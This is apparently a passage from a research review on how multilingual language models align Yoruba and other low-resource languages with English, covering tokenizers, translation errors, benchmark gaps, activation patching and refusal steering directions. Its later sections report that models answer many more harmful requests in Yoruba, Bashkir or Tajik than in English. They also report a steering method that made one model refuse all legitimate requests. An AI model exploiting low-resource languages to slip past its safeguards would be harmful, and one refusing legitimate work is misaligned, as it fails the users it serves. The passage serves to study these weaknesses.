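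Better tokenizers also made the models better at predicting text in general, which might have explained the closer alignment. When von Rad and colleagues estimated the effect of vocabulary on alignment among checkpoints of equal quality, about three quarters of it remained.

The tokenizer affected alignment mostly in the first nine of the 16 layers. In the later layers, alignment was high with every tokenizer, so these results don't explain why Yoruba matches English poorly even at the best layer. However, von Rad and colleagues trained each model only once, and all five languages had plenty of text. A bad tokenizer may do more damage when text is scarce.

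### Script, shared vocabulary and distance

Languages with the same script can share tokens, especially for names and loanwords. A shared token has the same input vector in both languages, which could give the model a starting point for matching the rest. In von Rad and colleagues' experiment, English helped French and made little difference to German, but slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese. This pattern held for all four tokenizers, so unequal vocabulary doesn't explain it. But with only two languages in each group, script is hard to separate from other differences, and the researchers describe the gap without claiming to explain it.

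Sharing tokens helps less if the tokens mean different things in each language. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (2025) proposes measuring how well the tokens of two languages line up in translated text. This measure generally predicted transfer between languages better than counting identical tokens did. The exception was recognizing names, probably because names are often spelled the same in both languages.

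Yoruba uses Latin letters, so script cannot be its main obstacle. Script also cannot be the only thing that separates languages, because Swahili and Danish both use the Latin alphabet and still differ in how well they match English.

Distance in grammar and vocabulary is another possible cause. If two languages arrange sentences differently, the model must process the same meaning differently in each before their hidden states can match. This may be why the Bantu languages aligned less well with the European ones in Riemenschneider and Frank's model, despite equal amounts of text. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), transfer between languages fell as grammatical distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66. In four of the five most distant languages, however, the probe itself did no better than chance. Without those four, the correlation weakened to −0.47.

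*Cloned languages* remove distance. Researchers copy a tokenizer's vocabulary, so that the same English sentence can be encoded with either the original tokens or the copies. This creates two languages with identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) and *PreAlign* (2024) both use this design, and *PreAlign* gives the clone much less training text than English. If a clone fails to align, distance cannot be the reason, but a clone that aligns does not show that a real language would, because a clone is the easiest possible case.

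Luxembourgish is the nearest natural equivalent. It uses the Latin script, is closely related to German and has many French loanwords, yet Philippy and colleagues report that large commercial models write it less fluently than neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German. Being close to a well-covered language is therefore not enough for models to write a language well. Their evidence covers only performance, so it does not show where Luxembourgish lies in the shared space.

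### Parallel and mixed-language text

Translated documents could link two languages directly, because a model can use an English sentence to predict the translation that follows. Mixed-language text may do the same on a smaller scale by placing words from both languages in one context. Low-resource languages have few such documents, and those few can be unreliable. Philippy and colleagues checked four collections of English–Luxembourgish translations and found that the share of supposedly Luxembourgish sentences identified as another language ranged from 0.77% in WikiMatrix to 99.42% in CCMatrix.

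They describe good parallel text as an anchor that improves alignment. But when Leino and Tiedemann varied the amount of parallel text during training, it made little difference to how well English and Finnish ended up aligned. Both findings may hold, since Finnish has plenty of ordinary text from which a model can learn how the two languages correspond. Repeating the experiment with little Finnish text would show whether translations can make up for the shortage.

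### Causes that occur together

Comparing fully trained models across many languages rarely separates these causes. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that shared tokens, shared grammatical features and overall similarity between languages all correlate with one another, so a language that looks distant on one measure usually looks distant on the others.

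*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), which compares language models with brain activity, estimates that at least ten languages are needed to separate grammatical distance from fertility and share of training text. Even thirty would not be enough if every language with little text were also distant and badly tokenized. The most useful languages are exceptions to this pattern, such as Luxembourgish, which has little text but close relatives, and Japanese, which has plenty of text but a different script.

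Some of the causes also produce others. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a sample of text, so a language with little text usually gets few entries, and its fertility (the average number of tokens per word) rises. Researchers who compare only languages with equal fertility therefore miss the effect that scarce text has through the tokenizer. Experiments that change one factor are more informative than correlations for this reason, even when they use only a few languages.

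### Errors in the test sentences

Translation errors can lower any language's alignment score, not only that of Yoruba in Said and Shock's study. They may be more common in low-resource languages, where fewer people can check the translations. Scarce text could then correlate with poor alignment even without any difference inside the model.

Human translation doesn't remove the problem. Adewumi and colleagues found the bird "crane" translated as brandy in Alabi and colleagues' Yoruba word pairs. Of the 446 English words, 98 had no one-word equivalent, so "laboratory", for example, became a phrase meaning "research room". Even correct spelling is open to dispute. When Túbòsún and colleagues compared 1,112 of their sentences with the closest published versions, 34% differed in at least one accent or dot. Some of these differences were corrections, others came from rewording, and some were probably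 new mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much translation errors could explain. If a share e of the translations is so bad that those sentences cannot match, then

observed score = (1 − e) × score with correct translations

In Kargaran and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B matched about 32 of 100 Yoruba sentences, 68 of 100 Igbo sentences and 91 of 100 Swahili sentences. Translation errors alone could explain the gap between Yoruba and Swahili only if about 65% of the Yoruba sentences were unusable, which is very unlikely for professional translations. But errors in about a quarter of the Igbo sentences would be enough to explain the gap between Igbo and Swahili.

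## How much does the separation cost in performance?

The strongest models of 2026 lose very little accuracy when they answer multiple-choice questions in Yoruba instead of English, while smaller and older models lose much more. How much of the loss comes from the separation inside the model is less clear. One study, which did not include Yoruba, found that in better-covered languages, a model's middle-layer hidden states tend to match the English ones slightly less well on questions it gets wrong. Inserting the English hidden states at those layers corrected many of the errors.

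### The size of the gap

Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives scores for four Claude models on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
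| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Yoruba scores lowest of the 15 languages on the page for every model, and its gap with Swahili grows from 0.7 points in Fable to 7 points in Haiku. The effect on a user is larger than these percentages suggest. If Haiku answered 85% of the English questions correctly (Anthropic doesn't give the figure), its Yoruba accuracy would be 74%, and its error rate would rise from 15% to 26%.

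An earlier version of Anthropic's table gave scores for five older model configurations. The best reached 80.3% of its English score in Yoruba, and the weakest reached 52.7%. The gap has probably narrowed a great deal since then, though the two tables are not strictly comparable because the earlier one used a different translated edition of the test.

*IrokoBench* (2024) tests three skills in African languages, using human translations. AfriXNLI tests whether a model can identify if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. AfriMMLU contains multiple-choice knowledge questions, and AfriMGSM contains arithmetic word problems. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* compares performance on these tasks in English with the average across 14 African languages, including Yoruba and Swahili.

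| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, English | 88.5 | 87.0 | 65.5 |
| Inference, African average | 67.5 | 66.5 | 51.2 |
| Knowledge, English | 71.4 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Knowledge, African average | 60.2 | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic, English | 82.4 | 92.8 | 87.6 |
| Arithmetic, African average | 59.9 | 67.5 | 47.5 |

Small models do far worse. *AfriqueLLM* reports that, in African languages, the 4-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 averages 9% on arithmetic and 35% on natural language inference, where guessing would give 33%.

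The arithmetic results show the effect of language most clearly, because the problems require no knowledge of Africa and the answer is a number in any language. The 20 to 40 points that these models lose therefore cannot come from missing facts. *IrokoBench* also found that some larger models trained mainly on English solved more of the problems when the questions were first translated into English than in the original language.

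### Missing facts

Results on knowledge questions are harder to interpret. A model may fail a Yoruba question because it never learned the fact in any language, or because it learned the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked in Yoruba. Separation could explain only the second kind of failure.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by asking eight models the same 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, in English, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. It asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Native speakers of the Nigerian languages wrote the questions, and Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against official figures. The table shows the eight models' average accuracy.

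| Country in the question | English (%) | Yoruba (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2 | 26.6 | 23.6 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

Afolabi and colleagues emphasize that the models answer only a fifth of the Nigerian questions correctly even in English, so most of the problem there is missing knowledge. The American and British questions are a better measure of how much the separation hurts performance, because the models know many more of the answers. Accuracy on these questions falls by almost half when they are asked in Yoruba instead of English.

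The size of the loss again depends on the model. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5 drops from 28% in English to 24% in Yoruba and GPT-5.6 from 28% to 22%, while Qwen3 drops from 18% to 5% and Mistral Large 3 from 17% to 2%. Differences of a few points between models mean little here. As Afolabi and colleagues point out, 81 of the Nigerian items come from a single survey report, so a model that has memorized one table could answer many of them.

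### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Nigerian Pidgin is a creole that takes much of its vocabulary from English. It has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, fewer than Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa. Yet on the Nigerian questions, switching from English to Pidgin lowers the eight models' scores by less than 3 points on average, compared with 9 for Yoruba. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers judged whether each reply showed that the model had understood the prompt. Qwen3 32B scored 0.99 in English, 0.87 in Pidgin and 0.08 in Yoruba.

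Performance therefore doesn't depend only on the amount of text in a language. A model can process much of a Pidgin sentence using what it learned from English, which it can't do with Yoruba. This fits the idea that closeness to English matters, but neither study measured hidden states, so we don't know how closely Pidgin sentences match English ones in the middle layers. Pidgin's advantage may come mostly from the tokens it shares with English.

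### Alignment as a predictor of accuracy

Models tend to be more accurate in languages that they align closely with English, as we would expect if separation reduces accuracy. Kargaran and colleagues score alignment by counting how many sentences are most similar to their own English translation, and this score correlates strongly with accuracy across languages. The score needs only a set of translated sentences, so it can give a rough estimate of accuracy in a language that has no tests of its own.

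However, the separation may predict performance well without causing it, because the amount of training text could affect both. The *AfriqueLLM* corpus, collected from public sources, contains 2.92 billion tokens of Swahili and 258 million of Yoruba. With eleven times as much Swahili text, a model would learn more words and facts from it and also align Swahili better with English. *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 64 African languages and found that performance varies with the amount of text available.

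A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the amount of text correlates at 0.9 with alignment and at 0.9 with accuracy, and nothing else connects the two. They will still correlate with each other at

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

although improving the alignment would not change the accuracy at all. One way around this problem is to compare different questions within a single language, because the amount of text is then the same for all of them.

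### Right and wrong answers in the same language

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 24 languages other than English, using three multiple-choice tests that exist in parallel translations. Belebele has 900 questions about short passages, each with four answers to choose from. XStoryCloze has 1,511 short stories, each with two possible endings. XCOPA has 500 statements, and for each one the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect.

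The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in English. For each other language, they split these into questions the model also got right and questions it got wrong. They then measured whether the two groups differed in alignment, using a score they call the *Discriminative Alignment Index* (DALI).

The index is 1 or 0 for each question at each layer. For a story with two endings, let e₁ and e₂ be the hidden states at the end of the English story with the first and the second ending, and let t₁ and t₂ be those of the translations. The index is 1 if

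cos(e₁, t₁) > cos(e₁, t₂) and cos(e₂, t₂) > cos(e₂, t₁)

so each English version has to be more similar to its own translation than to the translation with the other ending. With four possible answers, the same condition applies to every pair of different answers, which makes twelve comparisons.

This test is fairly easy to pass. Suppose the matching pairs have cosines of 0.91 and 0.90, and the non-matching pairs have cosines of 0.88 and 0.87. The index is 1, but the two English versions tell the same story with different endings, so they might have a cosine of 0.96 with each other. The model would then represent the language of the text more distinctly than its ending. This example would fail a stricter version of the index, which requires the matching pairs to be more similar than two different versions in the same language. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of the Hindi stories pass the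 ordinary test, but only 64.9% pass the strict one.

As a third measure, Ravisankar and colleagues applied the sentence-matching test to the passages and stories themselves. On Belebele, a passage passes only if it is more similar to its translation than to any of about 1,800 alternatives, so passing by chance is very unlikely.

For each measure and language, the table uses the layer at which the most questions passed, usually between layers 7 and 14 of 32 on Belebele. It shows the pass rate for questions answered correctly minus the pass rate for those answered incorrectly, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

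| Language | Right / wrong answers | DALI | Strict DALI | Passage matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 608 / 115 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 11.9* |
| German | 586 / 137 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 14.4* |
| Hindi | 466 / 257 | 8.3* | 0.4 | 6.8* |
| Italian | 575 / 148 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 614 / 109 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Spanish | 588 / 135 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Thai | 482 / 241 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Across all three tests, 30 of the 33 differences for this model are positive and eight are significant, five of them for Hindi. With 33 tests at this threshold, we would expect one or two significant results by chance, so the pattern is probably real. Ravisankar and colleagues call the association strong, but it is better described as consistent but small. In French and German, most of the questions the model gets wrong are about as well aligned as those it gets right. An instruction-trained version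 of Llama 3.1 8B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B gave similar results.

Comparing questions within a language rules out the amount of text as an explanation for the difference, but other explanations remain. A badly translated passage would match English poorly and also make its questions harder to answer. Unusual vocabulary could have the same two effects.

The 24 languages don't include Yoruba or Swahili, because the researchers chose languages that the models' developers say the models support. Belebele exists in Yoruba, so others could repeat the comparison in that language. But Llama 3.1 8B might answer few Yoruba questions correctly except by guessing, which would make the two groups hard to compare.

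### Correcting errors with English hidden states

To test for a causal effect, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching, as Körner and colleagues did with EuroLLM. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and the same seven languages. They labelled the possible answers with letters, the same letters in every language, and took the letter with the highest score as the model's answer. For an Italian question that the model got wrong, the procedure is as follows:

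1. Run the model on the English version, which it answers correctly, and save the hidden state of the second-to-last token after each layer.
2. Run the model on the Italian version up to a chosen layer, such as layer 14.
3. Replace the hidden state of the second-to-last Italian token with the saved English one from the same layer, and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Check whether the correct letter now has the highest score, then repeat the procedure for every other layer.

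Belebele had 148 such Italian questions. Replacing the hidden state in the first dozen or so layers corrected few of them, while replacing it at layer 14 corrected 102 (68.9%). After about layer 25, the success rate fell again, because by then the model had already used the Italian hidden state to choose its answer.

When the experiment was repeated on the last token, from which the model predicts the answer, the success rate rose sharply from layer 16 and reached almost 100% at the last layer. That final figure is trivial, because replacing the last token's final hidden state inserts the English answer directly.

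A similar problem could affect the middle layers if the English hidden state already contains the correct letter. As a control, the researchers inserted hidden states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter, and this still corrected some Italian errors. At layer 14, 61 of the 102 corrections happened only with the matching question, and the other 41 may not have depended on its meaning. The other six languages showed a similar pattern.

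These results show that the later layers can produce the right answer to an Italian question if they receive suitable hidden states from the middle of the network. For the 61 questions, the model had not built such states from the Italian text. Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from misalignment with English in the middle layers.

The experiment doesn't establish that much, because the inserted hidden state both moves the Italian one closer to English and supplies what the model understood from the English passage, possibly including the right answer. The control rules out an effect of the letter alone, but not of the answer's content. A hidden state from another language in which the model answers correctly might work just as well. Inserting Spanish hidden states for questions that the model gets right in Spanish would test this. Another test would take questions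 that the model answers correctly in Italian and move their hidden states away from English without changing anything else. If the answers then became wrong, distance itself would be harmful.

This limitation would be more serious for Yoruba. Even if a model understood no Yoruba, inserting the English hidden state would still correct many of its errors, because the English text supplies what the model failed to read. Successful patching therefore could not show whether the model understands Yoruba but represents it in a different place, or hardly understands it.

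### Errors in the last layers

Other errors arise after the middle layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2 7B and a small BLOOM model for simple facts, such as the capital of Canada, in up to 12 languages. They used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer through the layers, and looked at questions that the models answered correctly in English but not in another language.

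In Llama-2, the correct answer starts to rise in rank at about layer 12 of 32, even on questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, the wrong answer overtakes the right one at around layer 28, when the model switches to the output language. For example, when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, the model ranks Amsterdam highly in the middle layers but answers "La Haya" (The Hague). Wang and colleagues conclude that the model often finds the fact but fails to express it in the target language, and replacing the last layers with a simple linear map raised accuracy in both models.

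This is consistent with the patching results. Ravisankar and colleagues asked the model to answer with a letter, so it never had to put its answer into Italian and could not make this kind of error. Their questions also require the model to understand a passage, while those of Wang and colleagues follow a few fixed templates.

Wang and colleagues did not test Yoruba, but Afolabi and colleagues ran a related check in which they asked the Nigerian questions in Yoruba again and requested the answers in English. If the models had mainly failed at writing the answer in Yoruba, this should have recovered most of the 8.9 points lost, but average accuracy rose by only 1.9 points.

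The models answer nearly twice as many of these questions about Nigeria correctly in English as in Yoruba, so they must know some of the facts they get wrong in Yoruba. Afolabi and colleagues infer instead that a model that fails in Yoruba does not know the fact. The models more likely lose many of the answers before they start to answer, while reading the Yoruba question or retrieving the fact. Both steps would be less reliable if Yoruba were only partly joined to the shared space. The check on output language is weak, however, because many of the answers are numbers, which look the same in Yoruba and English, so changing the language could improve little.

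## Do steering directions found in English work in low-resource languages?

Steering directions found in English usually have some effect in low-resource languages, but it tends to be weaker and less selective than in English. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, one such direction roughly halved the share of harmful Yoruba requests that the model answered, but reduced that share to zero in most other languages. Most of this research is about refusal, and some of its findings seem to contradict each other.

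### How to find and apply a direction

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states while it runs, to change what it does. They usually find it by comparing two averages. For refusal, they run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Said and Shock computed their Africa-versus-West direction in the same way. To make refusals more likely, researchers then add r to the hidden states of all tokens at one layer,

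h′ = h + αr

where α sets the strength. If r comes from English text and the model is processing another language, r is an *English-derived direction*.

As with the Africa-versus-West direction, an offset between two languages cancels out of r. It does not cancel out of a single request's *projection*, which is its position along r:

p = h·r / ‖r‖

Suppose the model refuses whenever p is above a fixed threshold. If all of a language's hidden states lie lower along r than the English ones, the model will refuse less often in that language, even if r separates its harmful requests from its harmless ones.

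In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests per language. They tried every layer and several token positions, rejected directions that changed the model's other predictions too much, and kept the one that controlled refusals most strongly. They also tested whether a model's own refusals depend on the direction by using it to weaken refusal.

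### How often models refuse in Yoruba

The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests that three models answered, for four of the 14 languages in the study.

| Model | English | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The researchers used Google Translate to translate the requests, and some of the Yoruba versions may no longer have been harmful. Translated back into English, the Yoruba requests scored 72 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, the lowest of the eleven languages checked. The others scored 82 or more. But bad translation is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2% versus 83%.

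*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, another Nigerian language. That test used only 14 requests, too few to compare the four languages reliably. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

Refusal rates can also make a model look safer than it is. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that answers in African languages are more often both unsafe and badly written than answers in English, and that a garbled answer can be mistaken for a refusal because it is unhelpful.

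### What the 14-language study claims about Yoruba

Wang and colleagues call a language *safety-aligned* in a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, whether or not its hidden states match those of other languages. They found that a direction computed from any one safety-aligned language controlled refusal in the others. They claim this universality only for safety-aligned languages, which excludes Yoruba.

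Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced the share of harmful Yoruba requests it answered from 58% to 28%. In most other languages, the share fell to zero. German and Thai directions also left more harmful requests answered in Yoruba than in other languages. A direction computed from Yoruba mostly failed in other languages, although it worked better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

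The fall from 58% to 28% that Wang and colleagues report is substantial, which suggests that the English direction works in Yoruba to some extent. They nevertheless conclude that refusal is hard to induce in a language without safety alignment.

They also report that refusal directions are approximately parallel across languages, including Yoruba. To check this, they took one language's refusal direction at its best layer and computed its cosine with the harmful-minus-harmless difference in another language at every layer. In their plots, the cosine peaks at about layer 12 of 32 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 of 42 in Gemma.

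If Yoruba reached the shared space at a deeper layer, its peak might also be deeper, but the researchers don't mention such a shift. This is a weak test, because a direction taken from layer 12 tends to resemble differences near layer 12 anyway. The plots also can't show how strong the Yoruba signal is, because cosine similarity ignores vector length.

The *silhouette score* has a similar weakness. The researchers used it to measure how well harmful and harmless requests separate. For one request,

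s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to requests of the same kind and b its average distance to requests of the other kind. In Llama, the average score is 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yoruba thus scores higher than German, although Llama answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The score stays the same if every distance shrinks to a tenth, so two small clusters that lie close together can score as well as two large ones far apart.

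### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 62% in Yoruba, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

Adding the English direction reduced these shares to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The share roughly halved in Bashkir and Tajik, as it did for Yoruba in Gemma, so a partial effect is not unique to Yoruba.

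In the reverse test, raw percentages are misleading because the model refuses so few requests in Bashkir and Tajik to begin with. Ivanova corrects for this with a formula that amounts to

transfer = (refusal rate before − refusal rate after) / refusal rate before

A value of 1 means all the model's refusals in a language depend on the direction, and 0 means none do. The table lists the values the formula gives for the published rates.

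| Direction computed from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction transfers to all three languages. The Bashkir direction hardly affects English, and in Bashkir it has the opposite of the expected effect. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any language. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for Tajik, whose direction accounts for 63% of the refusals in Belarusian. The last two columns are less precise than the others because they are based on only about 70 refusals in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik.

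The layer where a language's direction best matches the English one also varies. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to it (cosine −0.01). Bashkir's direction is most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at about layers 20 to 25. Bashkir fits the idea that low-resource languages match English at a deeper layer, but Tajik shows the reverse. Steering each language at its own best layer would test whether these differences limit the effect of the English direction.

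At layer 30, the Yoruba direction also differs substantially from the English one, contrary to what Wang and colleagues report for smaller models. These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages to varying degrees, and was least confident about Bashkir.

### How much of the English signal remains

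Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured hidden states without looking at the models' answers. For each language, they computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference r_L and asked how much of the English difference r_E it contains:

retained = 100 × (r_E·r_L) / (r_E·r_E)

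The result is 100% if the two differences are identical, 0% if they are at right angles, and negative if r_L points partly the opposite way. These are the values at layer 16 of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

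Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, although Swahili has negative values in the other two models.

The requests in this table are translations that native speakers corrected. The researchers also had native speakers rewrite them to suit local culture. This changed the results little, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the differences for the two versions, so unfamiliar cultural references are not the main reason for the low values.

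A low value can have two causes, because the formula equals the cosine between the two differences multiplied by their relative length:

retained = 100 × cos(r_E, r_L) × ‖r_L‖ / ‖r_E‖

Dividing the published percentages by the published cosines shows that, in these models, the harmful-minus-harmless difference is 28% to 60% as long in the African languages as in English. Most of the cosines are between −0.15 and 0.15. So the models represent harmful and harmless requests differently in these languages, but mostly along other directions than in English. Some of the harmful-minus-harmless difference may also come from topic or wording.

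### How a direction can work where its signal is weak

Adding an English refusal direction can change behaviour even in a language where that direction barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses any request whose projection on the direction is above 6. In English, harmful requests project at 10 and harmless ones at 2. In Yoruba, they project at 3 and 2.5. Adding 4 to every projection raises the Yoruba values to 7 and 6.5, so the model now refuses both kinds of Yoruba request.

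| Request | Before steering | After adding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 10, refused | 14, refused |
| Harmless, English | 2, answered | 6, answered |
| Harmful, Yoruba | 3, answered | 7, refused |
| Harmless, Yoruba | 2.5, answered | 6.5, refused |

The difference is 8 in English but only 0.5 in Yoruba, about 6% as large, which fits the measurements by Oppong and colleagues. Adding 4 to the projection still makes the model refuse the harmful Yoruba request, as in the steering experiments. Later layers respond to the projection regardless of language, so the direction can work even if Yoruba text hardly activates it.

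But the model now refuses the harmless Yoruba request too. An addition between 3 and 3.5 would make it refuse only the harmful one, as would a vector that moves the Yoruba average onto the English one, but real requests vary far too much for such a narrow margin. Both Wang and colleagues and Ivanova tested the addition of a direction only on harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the steered models could still distinguish harmful Yoruba, Bashkir or Tajik requests from harmless ones.

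The example also suggests why English directions transfer to other languages better than the reverse. A direction computed from a limited number of requests contains some random error. Suppose this error has a length of 2 in both languages and is at right angles to the true direction. The cosine between the computed and the true direction is then

English: 8 / √(8² + 2²) = 0.97

Yoruba: 0.5 / √(0.5² + 2²) = 0.24

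The Yoruba direction would be mostly error, even if the true directions were identical. Researchers could test this explanation by computing the Bashkir direction from several thousand requests, which would reduce the error.

This doesn't settle whether the true directions are parallel. The studies may disagree partly because Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. In Yoruba, this leaves an unusual minority of requests, whose hidden states are probably closer to those of English refusals. Llama may also have been refusing in English, since it typically began its Yoruba refusals with the token "I", as it did in English, while Qwen and Gemma used Yoruba pronouns. But Ivanova followed the same procedure and still found that the Yoruba direction diverged, so the choice of requests cannot fully explain the disagreement. The studies also differ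 in models, layers and languages, and Oppong and colleagues did not test Yoruba.

### Refusal anchoring and over-refusal

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a method that imposes the English refusal direction on a model's hidden states as it runs, without further training. The method improved refusal of harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The paper also checks how the method affects harmless requests.

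The side effects depended on the model. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model refuses every legitimate request, the damage stayed below 0.08 in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B but reached 1.00 in Llama 3 8B.

For Llama, steering with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder avoided this problem. It changed the model's predictions 3.5 to 7 times less than steering with the difference of averages. A single feature may isolate refusal better, because a difference of averages also contains everything else that distinguishes the two sets of requests, including topic and style.

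The method failed in Arabic in every model tested, although far more text is available in Arabic than in any of the four African languages. Llama 3 had little room for improvement in Arabic because it already refused 80% to 90% of harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 11%, and steering still did not help. The paper attributes this failure to the geometry of the hidden states. But Wang and colleagues found that the same Qwen model refused about 84% of harmful requests in Arabic. Different requests or ways of recognizing a refusal could explain some of this gap, so the Arabic result calls for caution.

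### The assistant direction in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) examines a broader behaviour than refusal, the way a model normally behaves as a helpful assistant. Qwen3-32B answered the same 50 questions both without special instructions and while playing 30 roles, such as a doctor, a hacker or a shaman.

 For each language, they subtracted the average hidden state of the role-played answers from that of the ordinary ones:

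assistant direction = mean(ordinary answers) − mean(role-played answers)

The 31 languages don't include Yoruba. The researchers grouped the 30 languages other than English by their share of Common Crawl pages and compared each direction with the English one at layer 32 of 64.

| Share of web pages | Languages | Mean cosine with English |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 11 | 0.846 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 |
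| Below 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 |

Spanish has the highest cosine, at 0.911, and Swahili the lowest, at 0.378. To see how much of this could be random error, Yoo and colleagues computed the English and Swahili directions twice. The two English versions had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and the two Swahili versions 0.886. If the true directions in the two languages were the same, random error would only lower their cosine to about

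√(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93

The observed 0.378 is far below this, so the Swahili direction really does differ from the English one in this model.

The model played its roles convincingly in 82% of answers in the top group of languages but only 38% in the bottom group. The correlation between web share and similarity to English stayed at 0.774 when the researchers included the unconvincing answers. Languages whose text is split into smaller tokens also showed lower similarity, and tokenization and web share both remained significant when analysed together. However, GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speaker checked them, so worse translations could still explain part of the pattern.

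Chinese is an exception, with a cosine of only 0.621 despite its large share of the web. Like Japanese and Korean in Llama 3, it shows that plenty of text does not guarantee a close match with English.

Thresholds carry over even less well than directions. One safety method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum projection on the assistant direction and raises any hidden state that falls below it. When the minimum is calibrated on English, ordinary answers are on average above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The method would so alter normal behaviour in every language except English, most strongly in those with the least text. The fixed threshold in the invented example fails for the same reason.

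The choice of direction affects behaviour much less than these differences suggest. The researchers tested requests for the model to play a harmful character in nine languages, including Swahili and Javanese. Steering towards the assistant reduced the share of harmful answers from 51% to 23%. Using a direction from English instead of the language of the request changed the result by only about two percentage points, even where the difference was statistically significant. These are averages over the nine languages, so the choice could matter more in Swahili alone.

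### Sentiment and logic

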